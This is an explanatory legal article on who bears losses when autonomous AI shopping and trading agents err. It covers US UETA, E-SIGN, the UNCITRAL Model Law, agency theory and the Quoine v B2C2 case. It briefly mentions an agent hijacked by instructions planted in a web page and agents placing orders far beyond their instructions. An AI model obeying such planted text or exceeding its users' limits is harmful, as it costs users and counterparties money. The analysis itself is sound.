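# Who answers for harms when autonomous AI agents contract and act in commerce

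## The parties, and the ways the law makes someone pay

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as buying goods or sending messages, without a person approving each step. Businesses and shoppers have begun to give such agents work that used to need a clerk or a buyer, and some of that work goes wrong. Under present law, a victim cannot sue the agent, so a person or a company must bear the loss. It is often unclear which one, and most of the rules that decide this are much older than the software.

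Suppose a grocery retailer runs an AI agent that monitors stock and reorders from suppliers, and one supplier uses its own AI agent to handle the orders. The retailer needs 400 cases of strawberries, but its agent orders 4,000 at $20 a case. The supplier's agent confirms the price, accepts the order and books the trucks within seconds. The first person to notice the error is a worker on the loading dock. The bill is $80,000, including $72,000 for the 3,600 extra cases, which will rot within the week.

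The retailer is the obvious candidate to pay. It is the agent's principal (the person or company on whose behalf the agent acts), its user, and its deployer (the business that put it to work). Different parties can hold these roles. When a bank offers its customers a shopping agent, the bank is the deployer and the customer is the user and principal. The other parties here include two developers, the vendor that built the ordering product and the company that built the AI model inside it. The model's developer may never have heard of the retailer. The counterparty is the supplier, whose own agent accepted an order ten times too large without querying it. An insurer may also pay, but only if one of the others bought a policy that covers this kind of mistake.

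An AI agent cannot itself be made to pay. In most jurisdictions, only a legal person (a human being, a company or another entity the law recognises) can owe duties or pay damages, as Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains. An AI agent is not a legal person. It cannot own property or make a contract in its own right, and any account it spends from belongs to someone else. A claimant therefore needs attribution, the legal step of treating what a program did as the act of a person. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a startup founder whose agents scrape websites and write revenue forecasts for investors with no human oversight. If the scraping breaches a site's terms or the forecasts mislead, the same kind of conduct by a human being would be a civil or criminal wrong, but a court cannot order the program to pay.

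### How much agents do, and how much anyone checks

Agents still do little of the world's shopping. More than half of Black Friday shoppers in 2026 used AI to choose what to buy, according to Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) put agent-placed orders across the fraud-prevention company's own network of merchants in the week of Black Friday at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. The multiple is that large mainly because agents placed almost no orders a year earlier. Agents also often make mistakes. When the payments company Visa sent 22 shopping agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, according to Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*.

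Surveys disagree about how much companies let agents do on their own. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) drew on a May survey of 60 technology executives at large American firms. Every wholesaler and 90% of the retailers limited their agents to looking things up, and no firm fully allowed an agent to act alone. The strawberry order could hardly happen at those firms. Yet Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reported that 70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off. In a larger survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, 41% said their organizations let agents make or approve material decisions, as EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* reported in December 2026. The PYMNTS sample is small and covers only firms that deal in goods, which may explain much of the gap. Differences in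 wording may also explain much of it, since an agent that acts without sign-off may only be closing support tickets.

Records of what agents do are better evidence than executives' answers, though they provide little evidence about buying and selling. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million individual actions by agents running on the AI company's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. But almost half of the actions were software engineering, and e-commerce made up no more than a few percent.

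The closest parallel to the strawberry order is *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment that the same company, Anthropic, ran among 69 of its employees. Agents on both sides bargained over the employees' own belongings and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without going back to their humans for approval. One employee ended up with the same snowboard he already owned. In parallel runs, people whose agents used a weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair as everyone else did. Some losses will therefore never lead to a claim, because the people who lose money through their agents won't know it. This was a friendly market among colleagues, and strangers with more at stake would presumably test the agents harder.

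### From a loss to a payer

Liability depends a good deal on who suffered the loss. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, distinguishes the liability that follows when someone chooses to rely on an agent from what developers and deployers owe to outsiders. The retailer chose its ordering agent and could have read the vendor's terms first, while the supplier had no say in which agent the retailer used or how carefully anyone set it up. Both can seek compensation by the same few legal routes, but those routes do not serve them equally well.

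A commercial dispute usually starts with contract, the law of enforceable promises. A party that breaks its promise pays for the other side's loss, generally even if it tried hard to keep the promise. The supplier will argue that the retailer promised to buy 4,000 cases. Whether the agent's order counts as the retailer's promise depends partly on statutes about electronic agents, which nearly every American state has adopted. It also depends on older rules about authority, which cover both the power a principal gave an agent (actual authority) and the power outsiders reasonably believe the principal gave it (apparent authority). If the order binds the retailer, the retailer will turn to its own contract with the vendor, but the vendor may have disclaimed the loss there. *AI Agents Can Move Money* reported that the terms of AgentKit, a toolkit from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, provide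 that an agent's actions "are not acts of Coinbase". Such clauses do not always hold. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that a term placing all responsibility on the user may fail as unconscionable, meaning too one-sided for a court to enforce, though this argument is more likely to work for a consumer than for a grocery chain. A contract claim also reaches only the parties to the contract, and the retailer may have no agreement with the company that built the model.

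People can be liable for negligence even if they never made a deal with the victim. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. With an AI agent, the carelessness is a human's and usually comes well before the loss, as when someone gives the agent no spending limit or ships it with a known flaw. *AI Agents Can Move Money* says that a company is exposed if it releases an agent without reasonable safeguards, and so is a user who removes the requirement for human approval. In the strawberry case, however, a negligence claim would be weak. The retailer has suffered pure economic loss, which is lost money without injury to a person or damage to other property, and American courts often refuse negligence claims for that. They usually reason that such claims could multiply without end and that businesses can divide the risk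 by contract. Many of the losses that a buying or selling agent can cause are also purely economic.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it did everything a reasonable company would do. Its main commercial form is product liability, under which the maker or seller of a defective product answers for the injury or damage the defect causes. When the complaint is about a product's design, however, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which brings back much of the inquiry into care. American law is also unsettled on whether software is a product. Under the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive it is, but only human beings, not companies, can receive compensation. Product liability, too, generally excludes pure economic loss. If an agent ordered the wrong cleaning chemical and it burned a worker, the worker might have a product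 liability claim, but the grocer with a warehouse of spoiled fruit almost certainly would not.

A person can also owe money for someone else's wrong. Under respondeat superior, the standard example, an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their work, however carefully it hired and supervised them. The rule seems to suit AI agents because a business that profits from delegated work would also bear the losses, and the victim would not have to find the particular human who was careless. But the rule applies only when an employee has done wrong. Software is not an employee, and something without legal personality cannot commit a wrong in the legal sense. Kolt counts this among the open problems in the startup example, where the founder gave some initial instructions and the agents did the rest. A court could extend the rule by analogy, or it could treat the agent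 as a tool and ask only whether the founder used it carelessly, in which case a careful founder would owe nothing.

### What a company in between changes

A company, unlike an AI agent, is a legal person that owns its own property and owes its own debts. Under the rule of limited liability, its owners lose no more than they put in. If the retailer had set up a separate company to do its buying, given it $5,000 and run the agent through it, the supplier could still sue the buying company, but it would collect only $5,000 of an $80,000 judgment. Lawyers call a company that holds a risk or an activity and has few assets of its own a shell company, and they call a defendant too poor to pay the damages judgment-proof. Limited liability encourages investment, since few people would invest in a business they do not run if its failure could cost them their homes. A supplier can protect itself by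 asking for payment in advance or a guarantee from the owner, but a stranger whom the company injures has no chance to do so. Limited liability does not excuse an owner's own wrongs, so a victim can still sue an owner who personally set the agent up carelessly. But as an AI system runs more of the company, the owners do less in person, which leaves victims with fewer grounds for suing them.

Veil piercing is a court's decision to make a company's owners pay its debts despite limited liability. Courts reserve it for abuse, typically where the owners treated the company's money as their own or used the company to cheat its creditors, and the tests differ between states. It is poor protection for the supplier because it requires more litigation after the loss, and the outcome depends on bank records and minutes that the owners kept. An owner deciding whether to pay for a safer agent may therefore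 conclude that the risk of veil piercing is too small to justify the expense.

Anyone bringing a claim over an agent's mistake therefore needs good answers to three questions. The first is whose act it was. The order might be the retailer's because the retailer deployed the agent, or the vendor's because a flaw in the product multiplied the quantity by ten. Finding out takes records, and Zorz reported that only 49% of organizations can audit every action their agents take.

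The next question is what standard this person or company must meet. The law might require them to keep a promise, take reasonable care or pay however careful they were. Where the standard is reasonable care, a court will look at what similar businesses do, and common practice is undemanding. In the survey that EconoTimes described, just 6% of leaders said their organizations could monitor most or all of their agents, detect failures and recover from them. A court can find a whole industry's practice careless, but a defendant who followed it starts with an advantage.

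Finally, a party that is liable may be unable to pay. Suppose the supplier proves that the order was the buying company's act and that the company broke its promise to pay. If the company has only $5,000 and no insurance, and no court will pierce the corporate veil, the supplier bears the remaining $75,000 loss.

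## Contracts made by software: the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), usually known as UETA, is a short statute that governs whether an AI agent's order can bind the business behind it. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a body of lawyers appointed by the states to draft model legislation, wrote the Act, and every US state except New York has enacted it. The drafting committee formed in 1997, according to *The New United States Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* by Gabriel (2000), a committee member. The standard examples in the Act's official comments are a website that sells books and a carmaker's computer that reorders parts.

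As the commissioners intended, UETA lets electronic records and signatures satisfy the many older laws that required paper and ink, and otherwise leaves contract law unchanged. The Act covers sales of goods. It applies only between parties that have agreed to deal electronically, but their conduct can show that agreement. Two businesses that let their ordering systems trade with each other have presumably agreed.

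### What the Act provides

Section 2 defines an electronic agent as a computer program, or another automated means, that can start a transaction or answer electronic messages without human review. An AI agent that reorders stock easily fits this definition because it does not depend on how the program produces its output. The Act's definition of a "person" covers human beings, companies and other legal or commercial entities, but not programs.

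The official comments, which courts consult but need not follow, describe an electronic agent as a tool. The commissioners reasoned that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results, because the tool has "no independent volition of its own". They were thinking of programs that work within preset limits, but they foresaw that artificial intelligence might, within the Act's useful life, produce agents able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically". They wrote that courts could then construe the definition of an electronic agent to recognise the new abilities. This makes it hard to argue that an AI agent falls outside the Act altogether. It doesn't settle whether the user of an autonomous program should be able to escape a bad contract when the user of a simpler program could not.

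Under section 9, an electronic record, such as a purchase order, is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", and the comment treats an electronic agent's actions as those of its user. In one of the comment's examples, which closely resembles the strawberry retailer, a computer programmed to order goods when stock data falls within particular parameters sends an order in its owner's name, and the order is attributed to the owner. The comment contrasts the machine with the person "operating or programing" it. Today that phrase could describe a grocer that operates an agent, the vendor that configured it, or the company that trained its model. The grocer is the natural choice, because it is named on the order and receives the goods.

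A user can still show that an order came from someone else, such as a hacker, and security procedures help prove who sent it. They help less when an outsider hijacks an AI agent by planting instructions in a web page it reads, because the order then comes from the real agent with the real password. Section 9 does not make clear whether such an order is attributable to the user.

Section 14 removes the objection that nobody at either company meant to make the deal. Two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, and so can an electronic agent and a human. According to the comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. States have mostly kept this wording, as the Maine Legislature did in *§9414. Automated transaction*. Ordinary law still determines whether one side made an offer, whether the other accepted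 it and on what terms, so not every exchange between programs is a contract.

Mistakes fall under section 10, which has three rules for a change or error in a record that passes between the parties:

- If the parties agreed on a procedure for catching errors, and only one of them followed it, that party can escape the effect of any error the procedure would have caught.
- A human being who makes a slip while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can cancel the result if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must give prompt notice, return or destroy what arrived as instructed, and have taken no benefit from it.
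- Everything else goes to other law, including the law of mistake, and to the parties' contract.

A seller cannot use its standard terms to remove the second or third rule.

In 2000 Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN). Under its section 101(h), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract in interstate or foreign commerce solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN contains no test of attribution, so state law has to supply one. A state can displace E-SIGN's main rules by enacting UETA, but only in the official version, which helps explain why the state texts are so alike. *UETA Project* (2000), a New Jersey report on adopting the Act, took the view that a state could still add some consistent amendments.

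New York instead has its own Electronic Signatures and Records Act, which gives electronic signatures and records the same force as paper ones. The act has no rule on electronic agents, so a contract between two programs in New York depends on E-SIGN and the state's case law. Neither statute has a counterpart to section 10, so a New Yorker who mistypes an order has to rely on the general law of mistake.

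The commissioners also produced the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) in 1999, which covers software licences and similar deals but not sales of goods such as strawberries. Under UCITA, a person who selects an electronic agent is bound by its operations, but a court may grant relief if those operations resulted from fraud or "electronic mistake". UETA has no such clause. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted UCITA.

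### An order for 10,000 lamps

Suppose the owner of a small hotel tells an AI agent to buy 100 bedside lamps at $30 each. The agent orders 10,000, so the order comes to $300,000 instead of $3,000.

If the seller is a wholesaler whose own program accepts the order, section 14 defeats the argument that no human agreed, and section 9 attributes the order to the hotel. Section 10 offers the hotel very little, because the hotel had not agreed on a checking procedure with the wholesaler and the rule for human errors does not apply to an error made by the agent. Under the comment, this is a "system error" governed by the law of mistake.

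American courts often take that law from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, which summarizes case law and is also cited in the UETA comments. If only one party was mistaken, that party can cancel the contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, made the exchange materially worse for it, and was not a risk it bore. It must also show either that enforcement would be unconscionable or that the other party caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. The wholesaler will reply that the hotel took the risk by choosing the agent and setting no spending limit. If the lamps are still on the shelf when the hotel calls, a court might find it unconscionable to enforce a purchase a hundred times too large. If the wholesaler has already packed and shipped them, the hotel will probably lose.

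Even then, the hotel may not owe the full $300,000. If it refuses the lamps and the wholesaler can resell them, the wholesaler's damages are usually the shortfall in price or the lost profit. The strawberry retailer is worse off because nobody can resell rotten fruit.

If a sales clerk handled the order instead of the wholesaler's program, the evidence would change more than the law. Section 10 would protect a clerk who typed $3 instead of $30 into a form provided by the hotel's agent, but it would give the hotel no more protection than before. However, a clerk who read the hotel's order would have had a chance to notice the error in it. If the wholesaler supplies large hotel chains, an order for 10,000 lamps may look normal, and the hotel is still bound.

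The hotel can cancel if the clerk had reason to know of the mistake, unless a court decides that the hotel took the risk by deploying the agent. The clerk might have had reason to know if, for example, the hotel had bought 100 lamps every spring and its account listed it as having 60 rooms. If the same purchase history was in the wholesaler's database but only a program handled the order, a court would first have to decide whose knowledge counts, a central problem in the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2*.

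| Who made the error | Who dealt with the order | Governing rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hotel's agent | The wholesaler's program | Law of mistake | The order binds the hotel, unless enforcement would be unconscionable |
| The hotel's agent | A clerk with no reason to know | Law of mistake | The same |
| The hotel's agent | A clerk with reason to know | Law of mistake | The hotel can cancel, unless it took the risk |
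| The hotel's agent | A wholesaler that skipped an agreed check | Section 10, agreed procedure | The hotel can cancel if it followed the procedure itself |
| The owner, typing by hand | The wholesaler's program, with no chance to correct | Section 10, human slips | The owner can cancel after prompt notice and return of the lamps |

The first and last rows have the same wrong number and the same $300,000 bill, but the owner has a statutory way out after typing the order personally and not after delegating the job to an agent. This distinction was sensible in 1999, because the commissioners wanted sellers to add confirmation screens for human customers, and a business that automated its buying could look after itself. It is a poor fit for consumers with shopping agents. Future of Privacy Forum treats UETA as the law that applies when such an agent buys the wrong thing, and on the wording of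 section 10 the consumer is in the same position as the hotel, apart from any right to dispute the card payment. A consumer who types the wrong number into their own shopping agent probably has no way out under section 10 either, because the error must occur in dealing with "the electronic agent of another person".

A business can protect itself by agreeing on a check in advance. If the hotel and the wholesaler had agreed to confirm any order above 500 units by telephone, and the wholesaler shipped without doing so, the hotel could cancel as long as it had followed the procedure itself. A small buyer may lack the bargaining power to get such a term from a large platform.

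### Is the program a tool or an agent?

There are two theories of why the order binds the hotel. Under the first, the program is a tool and its output is the hotel's own act, as though the owner had posted a letter. Under the second, the program is more like a human purchasing manager, and the order binds the hotel only if it was within the program's authority.

Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, defend the tool theory, which they call the instrumentality principle. They are responding to Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who argued that programs which conclude contracts already function like legal agents. An agent with authority has some discretion and may make choices the principal would not have made. An agent also does not need full legal capacity, since a child can bind a parent to a contract that would not bind the child. Chopra and White thought the law could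 treat a program as having authority without making it a legal person.

Seng and Tan reply that even a child has to understand enough to consent to the role and carry out the task. They also cite the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, under which a computer cannot be an agent because it is not a person. Their claim that existing programs were "Weak AI" with no true autonomy is less convincing now than it was in 2021. Their legal argument is stronger, because becoming more capable does not make a program able to hold rights or owe duties. But it is partly an argument from definition. Chopra and White proposed that courts borrow the rules on authority, and courts have extended old rules to new things before.

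An agent that exceeds its instructions is a good test of both theories. If the hotel tells its software to buy 100 lamps and the software orders 10,000, then under the tool theory the order is the hotel's. The instruction is a private matter between the hotel and its software, so the hotel has to find a ground for cancelling the order.

On the agency theory, the instruction limits the program's actual authority to 100 lamps. The wholesaler must therefore rely on apparent authority, which has to come from something the hotel itself did, because an agent cannot create authority merely by claiming it. If the hotel gave the program its trade account and had paid for large orders before, the wholesaler could reasonably believe that the program had authority to place this one. If the program approached a new wholesaler with only its own message, there may be no apparent authority and no contract.

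The two theories often reach the same result. Under either, a seller with no reason to suspect an error can usually enforce the order, and a seller that should have spotted the error usually cannot. The theories differ in who bears the burden of proof, and that side will often lose a dispute over what a program did and why. Under the agency theory, the seller must prove authority, while under the tool theory, the buyer must prove a ground for escaping the contract.

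The agency theory can also leave the seller uncompensated. When a human agent exceeds their authority and the principal is not bound, the seller can usually sue the agent for claiming a power they lacked. A program has no money to pay damages, so the wholesaler would bear the loss from a transaction that the hotel started.

Critics of the tool theory also have a point. The commissioners said that intention comes from programming and using the machine, but a hotel owner who types one sentence into a product has programmed almost nothing, and the model may settle terms the owner never considered. Calling those terms the owner's intention is something of a fiction. The better defence of the theory is that the hotel chose to use the agent and could have capped its spending, while the wholesaler could do neither.

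UETA is closer to the tool theory. In one of its comments, a buyer's system changes an order for 100 widgets to 1,000, and the commissioners treat this as a problem of error rather than authority. But the section 9 comment says that the Act does not alter existing rules of attribution, and it gives the example of a computer ordering within particular parameters. A buyer whose agent went far outside its parameters could therefore argue that the order was never the buyer's act, though this argument is probably not strong.

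Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think agency law should not be applied directly to software, because the incentives and penalties that keep a human agent in line do not work the same way on a program. They instead treat agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. Part of their solution relies on the application programming interface (API), the channel through which one program sends requests to another, because the API's owner can restrict what any agent can do. They would also train models to observe something like a human agent's duty of loyalty, and have agents explain their actions so that a user can stop or reverse a mistake.

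For the hotel, this could mean an interface that refuses any order above 500 units until a person confirms it. That would be better than a lawsuit, and it works whichever theory is right. But the wholesaler would often control the interface, and a seller that can enforce oversized orders has limited reason to block them, though concern for its reputation gives it some. Desai and Riedl mention a company whose chief executive honoured the wrong prices its AI tools had quoted. When the safeguard is missing or fails, a court still has to decide who bears the loss.

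### The United Nations model law

The most developed newer text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. The accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025), explains that earlier texts were written on the assumption that the parties, or someone acting for them, programmed or operated the systems they used. The Model Law allows for systems that a third party runs and that the contracting parties may have little control over. It expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, whose output the user cannot fully predict.

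Article 7 lets the parties agree on their own procedure for attributing a system's actions. Otherwise an action is attributed to the person "who uses the system for that purpose", and the guide lists what may help to identify that person: who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, the nature of the contract and the customs of the trade. This is clearer than UETA's "operating or programing". The hotel deployed the agent and wanted the lamps, so the order is the hotel's, even though the vendor ran the software. Attribution cannot be denied only because the action was unexpected. UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own, but the guide adds that article 7 does not displace the law of agency.

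Article 8 is the main new provision, and it is optional. It bars the other party from relying on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. A clerk who knew that the hotel had 60 rooms could not hold the hotel to an order for 10,000 lamps. A wholesaler with no reason for suspicion could enforce the order, because whoever uses an automated system bears the risk of its output by default. In that situation, American law would still let the hotel argue that enforcement would be unconscionable. Article 8 preserves such rights where a country's law already provides them.

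The first condition may become harder to meet. It depends on what the user could reasonably have expected, and the guide says that information about the system's design and operation may be relevant. If the vendor's manual warns that the agent sometimes gets quantities wrong, the wholesaler can argue that the hotel should have expected a wrong quantity. As people learn that AI agents place strange orders, article 8 may protect the agents' users less, even against a seller that saw the error and kept quiet. A court could avoid this by asking whether the hotel should have expected this particular order rather than errors in general.

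It is unclear whether any country has enacted the Model Law. The status table UNCITRAL (2026) published in September has no column for it, so the table can't settle the question. The Model Law is still having some influence. A 2025 Commonwealth model law also covers automated contracting, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal, and it aims to spread UNCITRAL's newer texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. In Europe, the work has turned to standard contract terms. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, have circulated a working draft that the European Law Institute has not yet approved. The European Commission sought experts for a similar project in April, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *Experts to advise on AI-automated contract templates sought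 by EU Commission*.

A revision of UETA does not seem close. The commissioners, now called the Uniform Law Commission, announced seven committees in *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026), on subjects such as deed fraud and the ownership of pets after divorce, but none on UETA. The commission's *Study Committees* page lists one on state governments' use of AI, but none on electronic agents. Neither source would list a drafting committee appointed earlier.

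### Contracts but not torts

These statutes help settle whether a contract exists and whom it binds, but they do not decide who pays for a tort, which is negligence or another wrong that does not require a contract. UETA applies to electronic records and signatures that relate to a transaction, and section 9 attributes those records and signatures to a person, but not everything an agent does.

Suppose the hotel's agent sends the wholesaler so many messages while trying to confirm an order that the ordering system crashes for a day and other customers go elsewhere. UETA might help to show that the messages were the hotel's, but the wholesaler would still need to prove negligence, which is hard when the loss is purely economic. UNCITRAL's guide likewise describes attribution as ordinarily a step that comes before applying the rules on liability.

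Seng and Tan believe that the tool theory can resolve tort claims as well. The theory treats the software's act as the user's own, so the victim doesn't have to show that the software itself committed a wrong. But negligence also depends on what a careful user would have done differently. A hotel that bought a reputable agent, limited how many messages it could send and checked on it regularly might owe the wholesaler nothing for the crash, even though the order for 10,000 lamps still binds the hotel.

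## Trades made by software at a mistaken price: Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether a trading firm could keep 3,092 bitcoin that its software had received for 309 units of ether, another cryptocurrency. The ether was worth about 12 bitcoin at the market price. The main rule that might have undone the trades depends on what one side knew about the other's mistake, but software made the trades late at night, and no human knew of them until they were over. The court therefore had to decide whose knowledge counts. The same question arises when the wholesaler's program accepts an order for 10,000 lamps.

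### An empty order book

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. It placed about 98% of the market-making trades, using a program that took its prices from other exchanges. The Singapore International Commercial Court's trial judgment, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), traces the trouble to 13 April 2017, when Quoine changed some passwords for security reasons and forgot to update this program. The program lost its price data and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Quoine didn't notice because someone had disabled the alert.

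Over the next six days the existing orders ran down. Late on 19 April, the exchange's software used the few that remained to calculate that two customers who had borrowed ether from Quoine could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether on their behalf, at the best price on offer, to repay the debt. The first purchases were at the going rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, and the price rose as the cheaper orders ran out. Other traders' programs had reacted to the thin market by asking for as much as 1 bitcoin. Once those orders were filled, the cheapest left were B2C2's, at about 10 bitcoin.

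B2C2 was an English firm that made markets on 15 exchanges. One of its founders, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of its software, which calculated prices from the 20 best orders on each exchange. The software could not calculate a price from an empty list of orders, so Boonen had added a fallback price to keep it running. In June 2016 he set this at 10 bitcoin for one ether. He testified that he wanted a price B2C2 "would not regret" if somebody accepted it.

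The exchange took more than 3,000 bitcoin from one of the two customers, a firm called Pulsar, which had only 13.5 in its account. The next day Quoine cancelled the trades and took the bitcoin back from B2C2. B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible", but four weeks before the trades Quoine had posted a notice on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". Both courts held that the notice was not part of the contract, because Quoine had not told customers it was changing the terms. Quoine therefore had to argue that the trades themselves were invalid because its customers had made them by mistake.

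### What B2C2 had to know

A mistake by one party does not usually undo a contract, since people need to be able to rely on their deals. Under the doctrine of unilateral mistake, a contract can be undone if the other party knew about the mistake. Singapore has two versions of this doctrine. At common law, the contract is void, as if it had never existed, if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing. The second version comes from equity, a more flexible body of rules that judges developed to soften the common law. It applies even if the other party only should have known about the mistake, but that party must also have behaved unconscionably. The contract is then voidable, so a court can set it aside but may refuse if this would hurt an innocent third party.

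The leading Singapore case before Quoine was about a website that priced a $3,854 laser printer at $66. By the next morning, 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. Some of the buyers sued for delivery and lost because they had known the price was a mistake. They had seen the price before ordering, whereas nobody at B2C2 saw the price of 10 bitcoin before the trades went through.

Quoine asked the trial judge, Simon Thorley, to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor that night, where nobody would have agreed to pay 10 bitcoin. Thorley thought this artificial because the parties had chosen to trade without humans. Quoine also cited Chopra and White's theory that programs can be legal agents, but Thorley declined to rule on it. He compared the software to a kitchen blender, where the knowledge that matters is that of the cook who fills it and switches it on. For trading software, he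 reasoned, it is what the programmer knew when writing the relevant code.

The case therefore depended on what Boonen had been thinking in June 2016. The Singapore International Commercial Court accepted that he had considered a trade at the fallback price unlikely and had not thought in detail about how one might happen. He mainly wanted to protect B2C2 in a volatile market, though he also hoped to profit if something extraordinary occurred. Thorley called this opportunistic but not sinister, and B2C2 won.

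Quoine appealed and lost by four judges to one. The majority included the Chief Justice of Singapore and a former Chief Justice of Australia, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). Courts in other common law countries are therefore likely to take the majority's reasoning seriously, though it does not bind them.

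Unlike Thorley, the majority held that the customers had made no mistake about a term of the contract. Their orders were to buy at the best available price, B2C2's were to sell at about 10 bitcoin, and both programs did what their designers intended. The customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would not break down. The majority compared this to an 1871 English case about a man who bought oats believing they were old. Such a mistake does not void a contract unless the age of the oats is one of its terms. Quoine's argument at common law therefore failed.

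Assuming there had been a relevant mistake, the majority then considered what B2C2 knew. They asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the program, knew or should have known that nobody would ever accept his offer except by mistake, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. This test is hard for the mistaken party to meet, because the programmer only has to imagine one other reason for the trade, and Boonen could imagine a market upheaval.

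The appeal judges also lengthened the period in which the programmer's knowledge counts. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* notes that Thorley had considered only the time when Boonen wrote the software, while the appeal judges considered the whole period up to the contract. Without this change, a trader who discovered a fault after writing a program could leave it running to exploit the fault and still plead innocence. The change made no difference to B2C2, because Boonen had not noticed the fault before the trades.

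### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, agreed that there was no mistake about a term and that the common law could not help Quoine, but he would have set the trades aside in equity. He thought the court should ask whether any reasonable trader who knew what was happening that night could have seen it as anything but a gross error. Boonen emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought the email only proved what he knew afterwards, and that it suggested he had not planned to exploit a fault. Mance thought it showed that the error was obvious to anyone who looked.

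He objected that the majority's approach ignores the state of the market that night, which would be central evidence if a human had made the trade. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He also thought Quoine's carelessness should not decide the case, since the same thing could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable. The majority replied that the parties had agreed to trade without knowing the terms in advance and had not bargained for a right to review them. The majority saw no reason for a court to grant that right afterwards.

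Who kept the money depended on which of these tests applied. B2C2 had sold about $15,000 of ether for $3.7 million of bitcoin, at the notional dollar rates in its software. Quoine might try to recover some of its loss from the two customers, but they might have claims against Quoine. Because the price of bitcoin had risen so much since the trades, Thorley did not order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin itself. He left damages to a later hearing.

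The majority's result gives exchanges a strong reason to prevent such accidents. Thorley listed seven things Quoine could have done, including checking that customers had the bitcoin they were spending and halting trades when the order book was empty. By September 2017 Quoine had added a clause allowing it to reverse abnormal trades. But traders have less reason to be careful under this rule. B2C2's software limited how much ether it could sell in one order but not how much bitcoin it could receive, and the ruling gives B2C2 no reason to add the second limit.

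### How much depends on determinism

Both courts emphasised that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. This allowed the Singapore Court of Appeal to trace the price back to the person who had chosen it. It also supported the finding that there was no mistake about a term, since each program had done what it was built to do. Thorley expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

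Determinism, however, matters less than whether the programmer knows what trades the program might make. If Boonen's program had picked a random fallback price between 9 and 11 bitcoin, it would not have been deterministic, but he would have known just as much about its possible trades. A developer can also set up a language model to give the same answer to the same input nearly every time, yet nobody could say in advance what price it would quote in an empty market. The courts could inquire into Boonen's state of mind because he had chosen the number himself and could explain why. The appeal judges came close to this point when they added that the software could not develop its own responses to changing conditions.

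### The same night with a language model

If B2C2 had used an agent built on a language model, the company might have told the agent to keep quoting prices in all conditions and to avoid losses. When the order book emptied, the agent might have offered ether at 10 bitcoin without anyone having chosen that price.

The programmer's knowledge is a poor test when an AI agent makes the trade. The company that trained the model may never have heard of Quoine, and the employee who wrote the instructions had no price in mind. On the majority's test, B2C2 would almost certainly keep the bitcoin. The academics Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had criticised the trial ruling because it is unrealistic to expect a programmer to know of a future mistake. The majority answered that the programmer only has to foresee the type of mistake. That works for someone who writes a rule for empty order books, but a person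 who tells an agent to "trade profitably" may not have foreseen any type of mistake, so a firm would be safer if it gave vaguer instructions.

The deployer is a better candidate, and the majority already counted the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm" up to the time of the contract. A firm that saw its agent quote absurd prices in March and left it running in April could hardly plead ignorance. But a deployer doesn't know about trades made while they are asleep, and B2C2's founders monitored trading only during business hours. If only actual knowledge counts, a firm is better off not watching its agent. The rule against deliberately ignoring the obvious applies only to people who already suspect something. A court could ask what the deployer should have known, but in Singapore it would also have to find unconscionable conduct.

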